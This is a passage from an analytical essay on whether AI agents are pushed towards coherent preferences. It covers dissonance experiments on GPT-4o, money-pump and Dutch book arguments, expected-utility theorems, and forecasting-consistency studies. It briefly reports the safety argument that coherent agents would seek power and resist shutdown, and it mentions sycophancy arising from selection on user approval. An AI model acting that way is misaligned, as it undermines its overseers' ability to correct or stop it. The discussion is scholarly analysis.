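(The figures are in standard deviations, relative to the matching statistics essays.) In a direct comparison of the ratings, apparent choice made a difference of 0.98 standard deviations after favourable essays and 0.25 after critical ones. Better essays might have been more persuasive, so Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Adjusting for those ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice.

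They conclude that GPT-4o shows something that functions like a human self, while leaving open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

### Why the ratings followed the essays

Reconciliation doesn't explain the basic shift in ratings well. Unless GPT-4o started out exactly neutral about Putin, either the positive or the negative essays were on the same side as its existing view, yet its ratings moved after both. An extreme essay could still conflict with a mild view on the same side, however. When GPT-4o was ordered to write an essay, its ratings also shifted far more than researchers usually find in people, even though an order should reduce the pressure to reconcile its view with what it wrote.

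Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that a favourable text in the context may simply make further favourable text more likely. Cummins, Elson and Hussey tested this in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025). They repeated the first study three times, with the model writing the essay in some trials and the user supplying it in others. The model's ratings shifted with the essay's position, whoever had written it. They argue that nothing resembling dissonance is needed to explain this, because all the text in the context affects the answer.

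That explains the shift but not the extra effect of choice, which Cummins and colleagues did not retest. They point out that small changes in a prompt often have large and unexpected effects. Lehr and colleagues used one pair of instructions. Repeating the experiment with many wordings of "free" and "ordered" would show whether the effect depends on choice or on a particular phrase. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues say that new data refute the critics' evidence, and that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance.

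Deference to the user may also contribute. A user who requests or supplies an essay praising Putin might appear to admire him, and the model could adjust its ratings to match. But Tennant and colleagues found that stating a user's moral view shifted newer models' judgments towards it by at most 6.5% on average, although the models adapted their reasons as well as their conclusions. Deference is a better explanation for the disputed answers, because there the model gives up its own earlier statement when someone objects.

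The most plausible general explanation is that models imitate human text. This is partly compatible with coherence pressure, because a model that imitates authors who seldom contradict themselves will tend to avoid contradictions within a conversation. Violations fell when Filbry and colleagues asked their questions together, which fits this explanation, although the models may also have worked out some of the answers by arithmetic. The essays about Putin are weaker evidence of coherence pressure, because a model could follow their tone without detecting any conflict.

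GPT-4o may also have learned from its training text what a dissonance experiment is supposed to show. One way to check is to move the experiment to an invented setting, but according to *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tests language models on classic psychological effects, this rules out only word-for-word recall. A model could still recognise the experiment's general structure and produce the expected result.

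*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) reports simulations of three classic experiments, including Festinger and Carlsmith's boring-task experiment, using agents built from a language model. Some agents followed a decision procedure based on a psychological theory, such as Festinger's. A minimal agent without such a procedure showed no attitude change in any condition.

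## What the money-pump and Dutch book arguments prove

Training and the text of a conversation can push a language model towards consistency, whether or not contradictions harm it. The old argument that capable agents will become more consistent depends on contradictions harming those agents.

Two thought experiments support the argument. In a Dutch book, an agent accepts a set of bets that each look fair by its credences but together lose money whatever happens. In a money pump, an agent accepts a series of trades that each suit its preferences but together leave it worse off than when it started.

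### Losing money on contradictory credences

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also a credence of 0.6 that it won't. A bookmaker offers the agent two tickets, one that pays $1.00 if it rains and one that pays $1.00 if it doesn't. Each ticket is worth $0.60 by the agent's credences, so the agent pays $1.20 for the pair. Exactly one ticket will win, so the agent gets $1.00 back and loses $0.20 whether or not it rains.

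If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the tickets instead. The agent would sell the pair for $0.80 and then pay out $1.00. Neither trick works when the credences sum to 1. As the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes such arguments, the agent loses to a bookmaker who knows no more than it does, so the fault seems to lie in its own state of mind.

Less obvious contradictions can cost money too. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain, 0.7 to a football match being cancelled if it rains, and 0.2 to both happening. The last number should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. These numbers are the prices in an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay on why advanced AI might reason with probabilities and utilities. The bookmaker sells the agent ten tickets on rain and ten on cancellation, refunding the cancellation tickets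 if it stays dry, and buys from the agent ten tickets that pay only if both happen.

| Outcome | Rain tickets | Cancellation tickets | Tickets on both | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | −$6 | $0 | +$2 | −$4 |
| Rain, match played | +$4 | −$7 | +$2 | −$1 |
| Rain, match cancelled | +$4 | +$3 | −$8 | −$1 |

De Finetti's theorem, which Andrews turns into a training penalty, extends this to any credences that break the probability axioms.

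The theorem assumes that the agent will buy or sell any given ticket at the same price. Yudkowsky admits that this would be foolish in real life, since a stranger who is keen to bet may know something the agent doesn't. He treats the bets as shorthand for a longer argument that only requires the agent to prefer more apples to fewer. For example, an agent that gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7 would swap one apple for a gamble that pays 0.8 apples whether the coin lands heads or tails, because it values the gamble at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples.

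### Paying to go round in a circle

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a candidate for a university job in 1955 and three possible contracts:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in prestige costs only $500. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up. He starts with A, and the dean charges him a $20 bribe to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate then has A again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

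A candidate who knew the offers in advance might avoid paying. In a milder version, the dean makes the same three offers and charges only for the last. The candidate can predict that if he holds B, he will pay to swap it for A. Accepting B would therefore leave him with A minus the bribe, which he likes less than C. So he takes C when the dean first offers it, refuses B and pays nothing.

Gustafsson's answer is to put the bribe first:

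| Step | The dean's offer | If the candidate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep A, for $20 | Go to step 2 |
| 2 | Take B, free | Go to step 3 |
| 3 | Take C, free | Keep A, free |

The candidate again reasons backwards. At step 3 he would take C, since he prefers it to A. At step 2 he is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at step 1 he is choosing between B and A minus $20, and he pays if he still prefers A at that price. He pays because he looks ahead, even though he could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer. Gustafsson raises the price of keeping A above $1,000,000 by adding more rounds.

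### What the expected-utility theorem assumes

A cycle is only one way preferences can be inconsistent. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern listed four conditions, or axioms, for preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, including a single certain outcome.

| Axiom | What it requires | A way to break it |
|---|---|---|
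| Completeness | For any X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y or is indifferent | Having no settled attitude to two very different goods |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | The candidate's cycle |
| Independence | If X is better than Y, a chance of X (and otherwise Z) is better than the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z) | Changing one's choice between X and Y because a coin toss might cancel both |
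| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse | Refusing any risk of death, however tiny, for an extra dollar |

Their theorem is that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

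expected utility = Σ P(outcome) × u(outcome).

For example, if u is 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, the agent prefers a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C to B for certain, because the gamble has an expected utility of 7 and B has a utility of 6.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed the axioms and derived the utility function from them. An agent that breaks an axiom is not an expected-utility maximiser, but their theorem does not establish whether it will lose anything or be exploited as a result. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that anyone who uses the theorem to show how people ought to choose still has to explain why rationality requires the axioms.

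Money pumps are meant to provide that explanation. Gustafsson thinks there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, and a near money pump for continuity.

Yudkowsky's example for independence uses a well-known experiment by the economist Maurice Allais, slightly adapted. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

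u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million),

and the other requires 0.5 × u($1 million) < 0.45 × u($5 million), which is the same inequality reversed. No utility function fits both.

To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that selects either the certain million or the 90% gamble, and starts on the million. The player will get nothing if a coin lands heads, and whatever the switch has selected if it lands tails. Before the toss, the player prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, and so pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, the player now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back. If it lands heads, the player has still wasted the first penny. As with the dean's first set of offers, a player who foresaw the change of mind would avoid the loss by leaving the switch alone.

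### The argument about advanced agents

Yudkowsky uses examples like these to support a prediction about AI. In one, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. She could have avoided this by trading at consistent rates, which amount to a utility for each fruit.

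The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more people by buying the machine instead. An administrator who saves as many lives as his budget allows must behave roughly as if he put one price on a life, even if naming that price would horrify him. Yudkowsky notes that this describes the administrator's behaviour, not his psychology.

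The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If no set of probabilities and utilities fits an agent's choices, there are situations in which it will follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none.
2. People will not be able to catch a sufficiently advanced agent following dominated strategies.
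3. So a sufficiently advanced agent will look to people like an expected-utility maximiser, at least approximately.

The conclusion leaves open what the agent will want. Yudkowsky says three pizza toppings can be ranked in six consistent ways, and any of them avoids the cycle. Other writers add that almost any agent with consistent preferences would want power and resources and resist being shut down, which is why the argument matters to AI safety.

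Yudkowsky makes the argument more cautiously than some who have used it since. He says that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, although people may be unable to spot any lapses that remain in a very capable agent. He also says that his demonstrations are not proofs. His confidence comes from the number of separate theorems that seem to support the same conclusion. He compares them to "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure".

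### Whether the theorems support the first premise

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems people cite for the first premise and found that none of them establishes it.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms maximise expected utility | Any link to dominated strategies |
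| Dutch book theorem | Only incoherent credences allow a sure loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any link to losses or preferences |
| Wald's complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

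Wald's theorem comes closest, and Yudkowsky says it is the real argument behind his examples. But it assumes two of the four axioms that the argument was supposed to prove. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, which tried to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities but overlooked the completeness axiom.

The money-pump arguments remain, but they rest on substantive assumptions. Thornley thinks that one of these, used in the argument for completeness, is probably false of advanced AI.

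### An agent with incomplete preferences

Thornley argues that an agent can always pick something and still have incomplete preferences, because there are two ways to have no preference between a pair of options. Someone who is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, and may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this second kind a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

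An agent with a gap in its preferences seems exploitable. Suppose it starts with the egg. It may swap the egg for the album, because it has no preference between them. It may then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, because it has no preference between those either. It now has the egg it started with and one dollar less.

The agent's preferences allow this loss but don't force it. Thornley proposes a simple policy that prevents it, under which the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. After giving up the egg, the agent refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album, which doesn't require it to act against any of its preferences.

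Thornley proves that this holds generally if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards. Suppose it can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. If both are worse than A, it will take A. So if it moves on and B is worse than A, C is not. C can't be worse than B either, because it would then be worse than A too. Choosing C, as the policy requires, therefore doesn't conflict with the agent's preferences.

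The candidate in the dean's office lacks this protection because his preferences are cyclic. He could follow the policy and refuse to pay at step 1, but after turning down B at step 2 he would have to refuse C at step 3, even though he prefers C to the contract he would be keeping. So an agent with incomplete preferences can have this protection while one with cyclic preferences cannot, although neither maximises expected utility.

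The outcome depends on the agent's exact policy. Thornley discusses John Wentworth's alternative, in which the agent trades only for things it strictly prefers. That agent keeps its egg in the example above. But if it were first offered the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, it would refuse the album and miss the extra dollar. Read literally, Thornley's policy doesn't prevent this either, since an agent that keeps the egg at the start has not yet turned anything down. To rule this out, the agent would also have to look ahead and count the egg plus a dollar among the things it was giving up.

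Under this policy, once the agent has given up the egg for the album, it behaves as though the album were at least as good. After enough trades, its choices might all fit some utility function, though a different early choice would have led to a different function. An observer who saw only one sequence of trades could then mistake the agent for an expected-utility maximiser, which is all that Yudkowsky's conclusion requires. An observer who could restart the agent could tell the difference by repeating the first choice with a dollar added to one side.

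The policy also depends on memory, so copies of an agent that share no record of the options they have turned down cannot apply it jointly, even if each copy applies it perfectly.

### Gustafsson's reply and the dispute over words

Gustafsson argues that incomplete preferences can force a loss. His argument starts after the agent has traded the egg for the album, when it can trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. He assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. The agent can no longer get the original egg and has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so taking the egg minus a dollar cannot be irrational. Yet the whole sequence of trades is irrational, because the agent could have kept the egg. If every irrational sequence contains an irrational choice, that choice must have been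 giving up the egg.

From this, Gustafsson concludes that the agent must keep the egg whenever the alternative leads to a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. He uses this general rule to build a longer money pump in which the agent's preferences force it to accept a loss.

It is hard to see what was wrong with giving up the egg if the agent would have kept the album. Thornley mainly replies that Gustafsson's argument is about what rationality requires, whereas the AI safety argument is a prediction. As a prediction, separability means that an advanced AI's choices will never depend on options it can no longer get. That is false of any AI that follows Thornley's policy, and an AI with incomplete preferences has a good reason to follow that policy. So Gustafsson might be right about rationality without giving us any reason to expect machines to have complete preferences.

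The consequences go beyond completeness, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that preferences are complete. (The dean's offers are an exception, since they involve only strict preferences.) *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) also analyses cases like the egg and the album, where a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. It concludes that such gaps need not be a problem for rational choice, and arguably are one only if the agent's preferences are complete.

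Much of the response to Thornley's post was about its title. One commenter objected that the theorems are real and obviously concern coherence, and compared the post to denying that impossibility theorems about voting exist because their assumptions might not hold. Another proposed defining a coherence theorem as any proof that an agent following certain principles will have a certain property. Thornley accepted that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result would meet this definition, but replied that the first premise of the argument would still be false. Thornley seems to be right about this, since changing the definition doesn't supply the missing proof.

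Critics also said that nobody holds the extreme view under attack, since it is easy to imagine a very powerful AI that is coherent except about one trivial matter that never comes up. Thornley answered that the target was a much weaker claim, namely that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation.

The critics' best challenge was to describe a highly intelligent and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't behave stupidly. Thornley's policy shows that such a system is possible in theory. Developers may still be unlikely to build one, and ordinary training may still produce complete preferences for some other reason.

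### Utility functions over whole histories

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), attacks the argument from the other end. He grants that advanced agents will look like expected-utility maximisers and denies that much follows, because anything can look like one. Take any agent at all and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

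A robot that only twitches scores 1 at every moment on its own version of this function, and any other behaviour would score less, so the robot maximises utility. But it has no use for money or power, and it would not resist being switched off unless its twitches happened to include resisting.

By the same reasoning, the candidate in the dean's office has made no mistake if he most wants a history in which he pays $60 and ends up with the contract he began with. Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives a more familiar case in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A traveller who flies out and back ends up at home with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has exploited her, because she wanted the trip.

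Thornley's claim that some agents cannot be expected-utility maximisers is compatible with Shah's claim that every agent can be one, because the two use different outcomes. Thornley's agent has preferences between things such as eggs and albums, and no utility function over those things can represent its preferential gaps. Shah's function assigns utility to entire histories of what an agent saw and did. The theorems don't establish the original argument's conclusion for outcomes like eggs and albums, where it would restrict how an agent can behave. They do guarantee it for whole histories, but any behaviour at all would then satisfy it.

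Defenders of money-pump arguments can restrict what counts as a distinct outcome. Gustafsson considers an agent that tries to escape a money pump by treating "A minus a bribe" as a different outcome when it could have kept A for free. If agents could draw such distinctions freely, no sequence of choices would count as irrational. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. This is reasonable in a theory of how people ought to choose, but it needs support as a prediction about AI, because an AI might care about the difference anyway.

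Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* gives a more useful reply. He accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses that when something is worth modelling as a utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed. Simplicity is a natural explanation for this. The twitching robot's utility function is a list of everything the robot would do, so writing it down takes as long as describing the robot, and nobody could use it to predict a twitch that wasn't already on the list. By contrast, "it prefers winning to losing" is a very short description of a chess program, and it helps predict the program's moves in new positions.

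Shah's construction is irrelevant if advanced agents have simple utility functions over things like money or territory, but that is a further assumption about what the agents want. Yudkowsky builds it into his examples, where Alice wants fruit and the administrator wants to save lives. Training might give AI such goals. An agent that developers grade on how much money it has at the end of a task will probably learn not to pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. Shah allows for this, since he rejects only the claim that intelligence by itself implies goal-directed behaviour, and treats whether people are likely to build goal-directed agents as a separate question. Grace argues that coherence still pushes agents towards having goals.

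### Coherent beliefs without a goal

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that the arguments apply only to things with preferences that their own choices could thwart. Many useful systems may not have any. A weather program that gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6 is incoherent, but it never buys a ticket, so the person who bets on its forecasts loses the $0.20. If a programmer corrects the second number to 0.4, the program becomes coherent without gaining any preferences.

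Rabinowicz lists Dutch books as arguments about beliefs and money pumps as arguments about preferences, and an agent can pass one test and fail the other. The candidate in the dean's office could have perfect credences about every offer the dean will make and still pay for a series of trades that ends where it began. A Dutch book works only if the victim wants money, or whatever else is at stake, since otherwise the loss would not matter. It doesn't restrict the victim's other wants or require them to be consistent with each other.

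Most of the evidence of coherence in language models so far concerns beliefs. Even in Smolin and Wilder's decision tests, the prompt supplied the payoffs or the threshold, so a model could answer consistently without any preference of its own about whether the patient was screened.

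## When a contradiction costs a language model anything

A money pump shows that an agent with incoherent preferences can lose money. Whether the loss makes the agent more coherent depends on what the loss affects.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts suggests three ways agents could become more coherent. An agent might notice that its preferences lead to waste and reform them. Its makers, or a selection process that rewards success, might produce more coherent agents. Or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. Grace gives the example of an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The program upgrades to a $7 membership to add morning classes, then saves $1 by accepting a deal that limits the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a more limited membership than the original $5 one.

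For this loss to make the assistant more coherent, four conditions have to hold:

- The conflicting answers have to meet. If the assistant had made each choice for a different user, nobody would have ended up with the bad deal.
- Someone has to lose by the conflict. A chatbot that gives two strangers opposite advice about vitamins may never pay for the disagreement.
- The loss has to reach something that can change, such as the model's weights, its stored notes or the current context. A higher gym bill affects none of these by itself.
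- Reconciling the preferences has to be an easier repair than patching one case. The assistant could learn to refuse evening-only deals and go on valuing everything else inconsistently.

### Putting a price on contradictory forecasts

Researchers can calculate what contradictory forecasts could cost before anyone knows which forecast is right. An early study, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for such contradictions. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 in 52.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5 and 10.9% for GPT-4. On a test of Bayes' theorem, GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, with large violations in 58.8% of cases compared with 68.6%.

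Each of those tests had its own scale. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put ten kinds of contradiction on a single scale, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. The forecaster's probabilities serve as prices. If the prices never moved, the trader could repeat a winning trade for ever, so the calculation assumes a market in which trading moves them. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns

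log p′ − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't.

Suppose the forecaster gives a question a probability of 0.7 and a paraphrase of it 0.4. The trader moves both prices to r, and earns

If a language model gives the same event a probability of 0.7 in one answer and 0.4 in another, replacing both with a single probability r changes its total log score by 2 log r − log 0.7 − log 0.4 if the event happens, and by 2 log(1 − r) − log 0.3 − log 0.6 if it doesn't.

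The two amounts are equal when r is 0.555, and the trader then makes 0.095 whatever happens, or 9.5 cents in a market scaled to one dollar. For any two forecasts p and q of the same event, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for a violation. The same gap gives a larger profit near certainty, such as 0.057 for forecasts of 0.01 and 0.11. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, reached the threshold on 56% of paraphrased questions from prediction markets.

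Forecasters that offered a trader less guaranteed profit also tended to be more accurate. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. The table shows the correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score across forecasters.

| Contradiction | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
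|---|---|---|
| All ten kinds combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) differs from P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) and P(not A) don't sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |

Consistency and accuracy correlate partly because better models are better at both. The error rate on MMLU, a general exam, also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38, so consistency was only a slightly better guide to accuracy than MMLU was.

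### Whether removing contradictions improves the forecasts

The trader's guaranteed profit is also the minimum amount by which the forecaster's total logarithmic score would improve if it adopted the trader's prices. Removing a contradiction therefore improves the total score of the related forecasts, but it can worsen the one forecast that somebody asked for.

In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, although the larger win can't be more likely than the smaller one. The nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this change reduces the total squared error from 0.04 to 0.025, in keeping with Joyce's theorem, but it also moves the first forecast from exactly right to 5 points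 too high.

Paleka and colleagues tried this kind of correction on GPT-4o mini. Their program wrote related questions, collected the model's forecasts and replaced the original forecast with the trader's price. The forecasts became more consistent on the targeted check, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together. The rate of large violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation but rose from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' theorem.

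Yuan and colleagues had more success by using the reasoning behind each forecast. GPT-5.1 searched the news and forecast each question along with about six related ones. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read all the forecasts and their reasoning and revised the probabilities. Its training loss gave about equal weight to the Brier score, inconsistency, and distance from the original forecasts. The table compares this method with alternatives on 1,587 new questions. Figures are changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

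| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that should sum to 1 | Probabilities in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile its forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

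The penalty for inconsistency removed contradictions but did not measurably improve accuracy. Most of the gain in accuracy came from combining the evidence in the reasoning. A version that read ten separate attempts at the same question, instead of forecasts of related questions, improved the Brier score by 8.9%, almost as much as the full method.

The second row also shows that training for accuracy can make forecasts more coherent. Training the model to be accurate while it could see the related forecasts removed about half of the violations in sums, even with no reward for consistency. But when GPT-5.1 tried to reconcile its forecasts, they became perfectly consistent and less accurate. A developer who wanted only accurate forecasts would have had no reason to include the penalty, and some reason to avoid the simplest ways of enforcing consistency.

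### Training that rewards results

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights based on the reward its attempts at a task earn, making high-reward attempts more likely. Whether contradictions lower that reward depends on what it measures.

Andrews cites a result from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, in which Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 54,000 questions about real events. Each forecast was rewarded separately, so the model faced no penalty for contradicting itself. The average profit a trader could make from its contradictions still fell, from 0.031 to 0.026. (The detailed results put the improvement at 15%, although the main text says 44%.) Violations fell by 67% when one event implied another and by 33% for paraphrases, but rose by 46% for an event and its negation. By this measure, training for accuracy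 reduced most kinds of contradiction but did not eliminate any.

A reward for a whole task could penalise contradictions more directly. If an agent's reward is its final balance, conflicting choices made within one task, as in a money pump, lower that reward, and training changes the weights in response. What the agent learns will probably depend on how varied the tasks are. If the same three goods always appear in the same order, the agent only has to learn to refuse the last trade. If the goods, prices and order keep changing, a consistent set of values may be easier to learn than a long list of exceptions.

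Chess programs can remain inconsistent even when only results count. Leela Chess Zero learned from the results of its own games and plays far better than any human. Fluri and colleagues gave it positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. Doing so changed Leela's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A position and its rotated copy seldom occur in the same game, so these contradictions rarely hurt Leela's results.

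Some of Leela's other contradictions would lose games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but at 0% after the move it recommended. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6 but did not eliminate them.

### Losses after training

In ordinary use, a model's weights don't change, and someone else usually bears the loss from a contradiction. The gym assistant's user pays the extra dollar a week. If the user complains in the same conversation, the complaint is in the context and the assistant may cancel the deal, but the next conversation starts without that complaint. The loss can affect the weights only if the developer later trains on records of the conversation and something in those records marks the deal as a failure.

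Developers also choose which version of a model to release, and customers can move to a competitor. This is selection in Grace's sense, but it is imprecise. Choosing one of eight versions conveys only three bits of information, too little to correct thousands of separate contradictions. The result also depends on what developers measure. Picking the most accurate forecaster will probably yield a fairly consistent model, given the correlation that Paleka and colleagues found, while picking the version that users like best may yield a sycophantic one. Developers who notice a contradiction can also train it away, but that correction comes from their judgment and doesn't require the contradiction to have put the model at a disadvantage.

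An agent that keeps notes between conversations is closer to the trader in the money-pump argument. It can look up what it paid last week, compare that choice with its current one, record that a series of swaps lost money, and behave differently next time. But it is doubtful that the loss would lead the agent to reconcile its preferences, because the easiest note to write is something like "don't take the evening deal". That note would prevent the loss without changing how the agent values mornings, evenings and money.

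Memory could also make an agent more consistent before it has lost anything. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma rarely abandoned an earlier answer it could see, so an agent that reads its own past valuations may repeat them. It may do so even if the first valuation was bad or somebody planted the note.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could let an agent with lasting memory lose money by trading three goods in a circle, then offer it a similar circle of trades with three unrelated goods. A control agent would lose the same amount through bad luck before getting the same offer. If the first agent avoided the new circle more often than the control did, and its notes contained no rule that covered the new goods, it would have learned something general about its preferences from the loss. If it avoided only the original circle, it would have learned a fix specific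 to those goods.

### Whether predicting words rules out coherence

All of this assumes that enough pressure could make a language model coherent. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that it couldn't. He argues that because a model selects words by probability, it is open to Dutch books and money pumps however large it is.

Suppose a model is unsure which of three views is right about A and B, two events that cannot both happen:

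| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| View 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| View 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each view is coherent. A model that always gives the likeliest answer follows view 1 on A and on B. But views 2 and 3 both give "A or B" 30%, and together they outweigh view 1, so the model answers 30%. With bets that pay $100, the model would buy A for $30 and B for $40, sell "A or B" for $30, and lose $40 whatever happened.

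The argument about preferences works the same way. Suppose the model gives the ranking ABC a weight of 0.4 and the rankings BCA, CAB and CBA a weight of 0.2 each. Then A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4, and B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Elections can produce the same kind of cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking.

Goldstein proves less than his title suggests. If one view has more than half the weight, the most likely answer to every question comes from that view, so the answers are coherent. Picking answers at random according to their probabilities is worse, because the model can then follow different views on different questions. Goldstein also assumes that the model's probabilities for different answers are consistent with one another, given what the answers mean. He considers whether a model could avoid the problem by being certain about likelihoods, but argues that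 training to predict text discourages that much certainty.

The weakest premise is that a model acts by choosing the likeliest description of an action. This is a fair account of a model trained only to imitate text. Goldstein calls later training irrelevant, because the model still turns probabilities over words into text. But later training can change what those probabilities track. For yes-or-no questions, Chandak and colleagues' reward for a forecast q was

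reward = −(q − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 or 0. If the event has a chance c of happening, the average reward is highest when q equals c. A model with the evidence in the table would therefore earn most by answering 21% for A, even though none of the three views gives that number. The best answers for B and for "A or B" are 25% and 46%, which fit together. Once training had made those the likeliest answers, a model that always chose the likeliest answer would be coherent. Goldstein recommends the same weighted average for a person who is unsure of the chances.

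Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, explain that ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to copy target answers, whereas reinforcement learning trains it to maximise the expected reward of whole attempts. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that rewarding only right answers can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves, because the reward doesn't distinguish a confident error from a cautious guess. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only accuracy, the model's stated confidence became so unreliable that it would have scored better by always reporting zero confidence.

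Goldstein has therefore identified a source of incoherence in models that imitate text, but it does not limit every language model. Training on outcomes is never complete, and the models that Potash and Filbry and colleagues tested still contradicted themselves between conversations.

Goldstein accepts that a model can be coherent within a single conversation, where its earlier answers may leave only one consistent reply. He also suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI. This would be less reliable against an AI that kept a shared record of its trades, since the record could keep its choices consistent, as earlier answers can in a long conversation.

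### Whether the pressure leads towards goals

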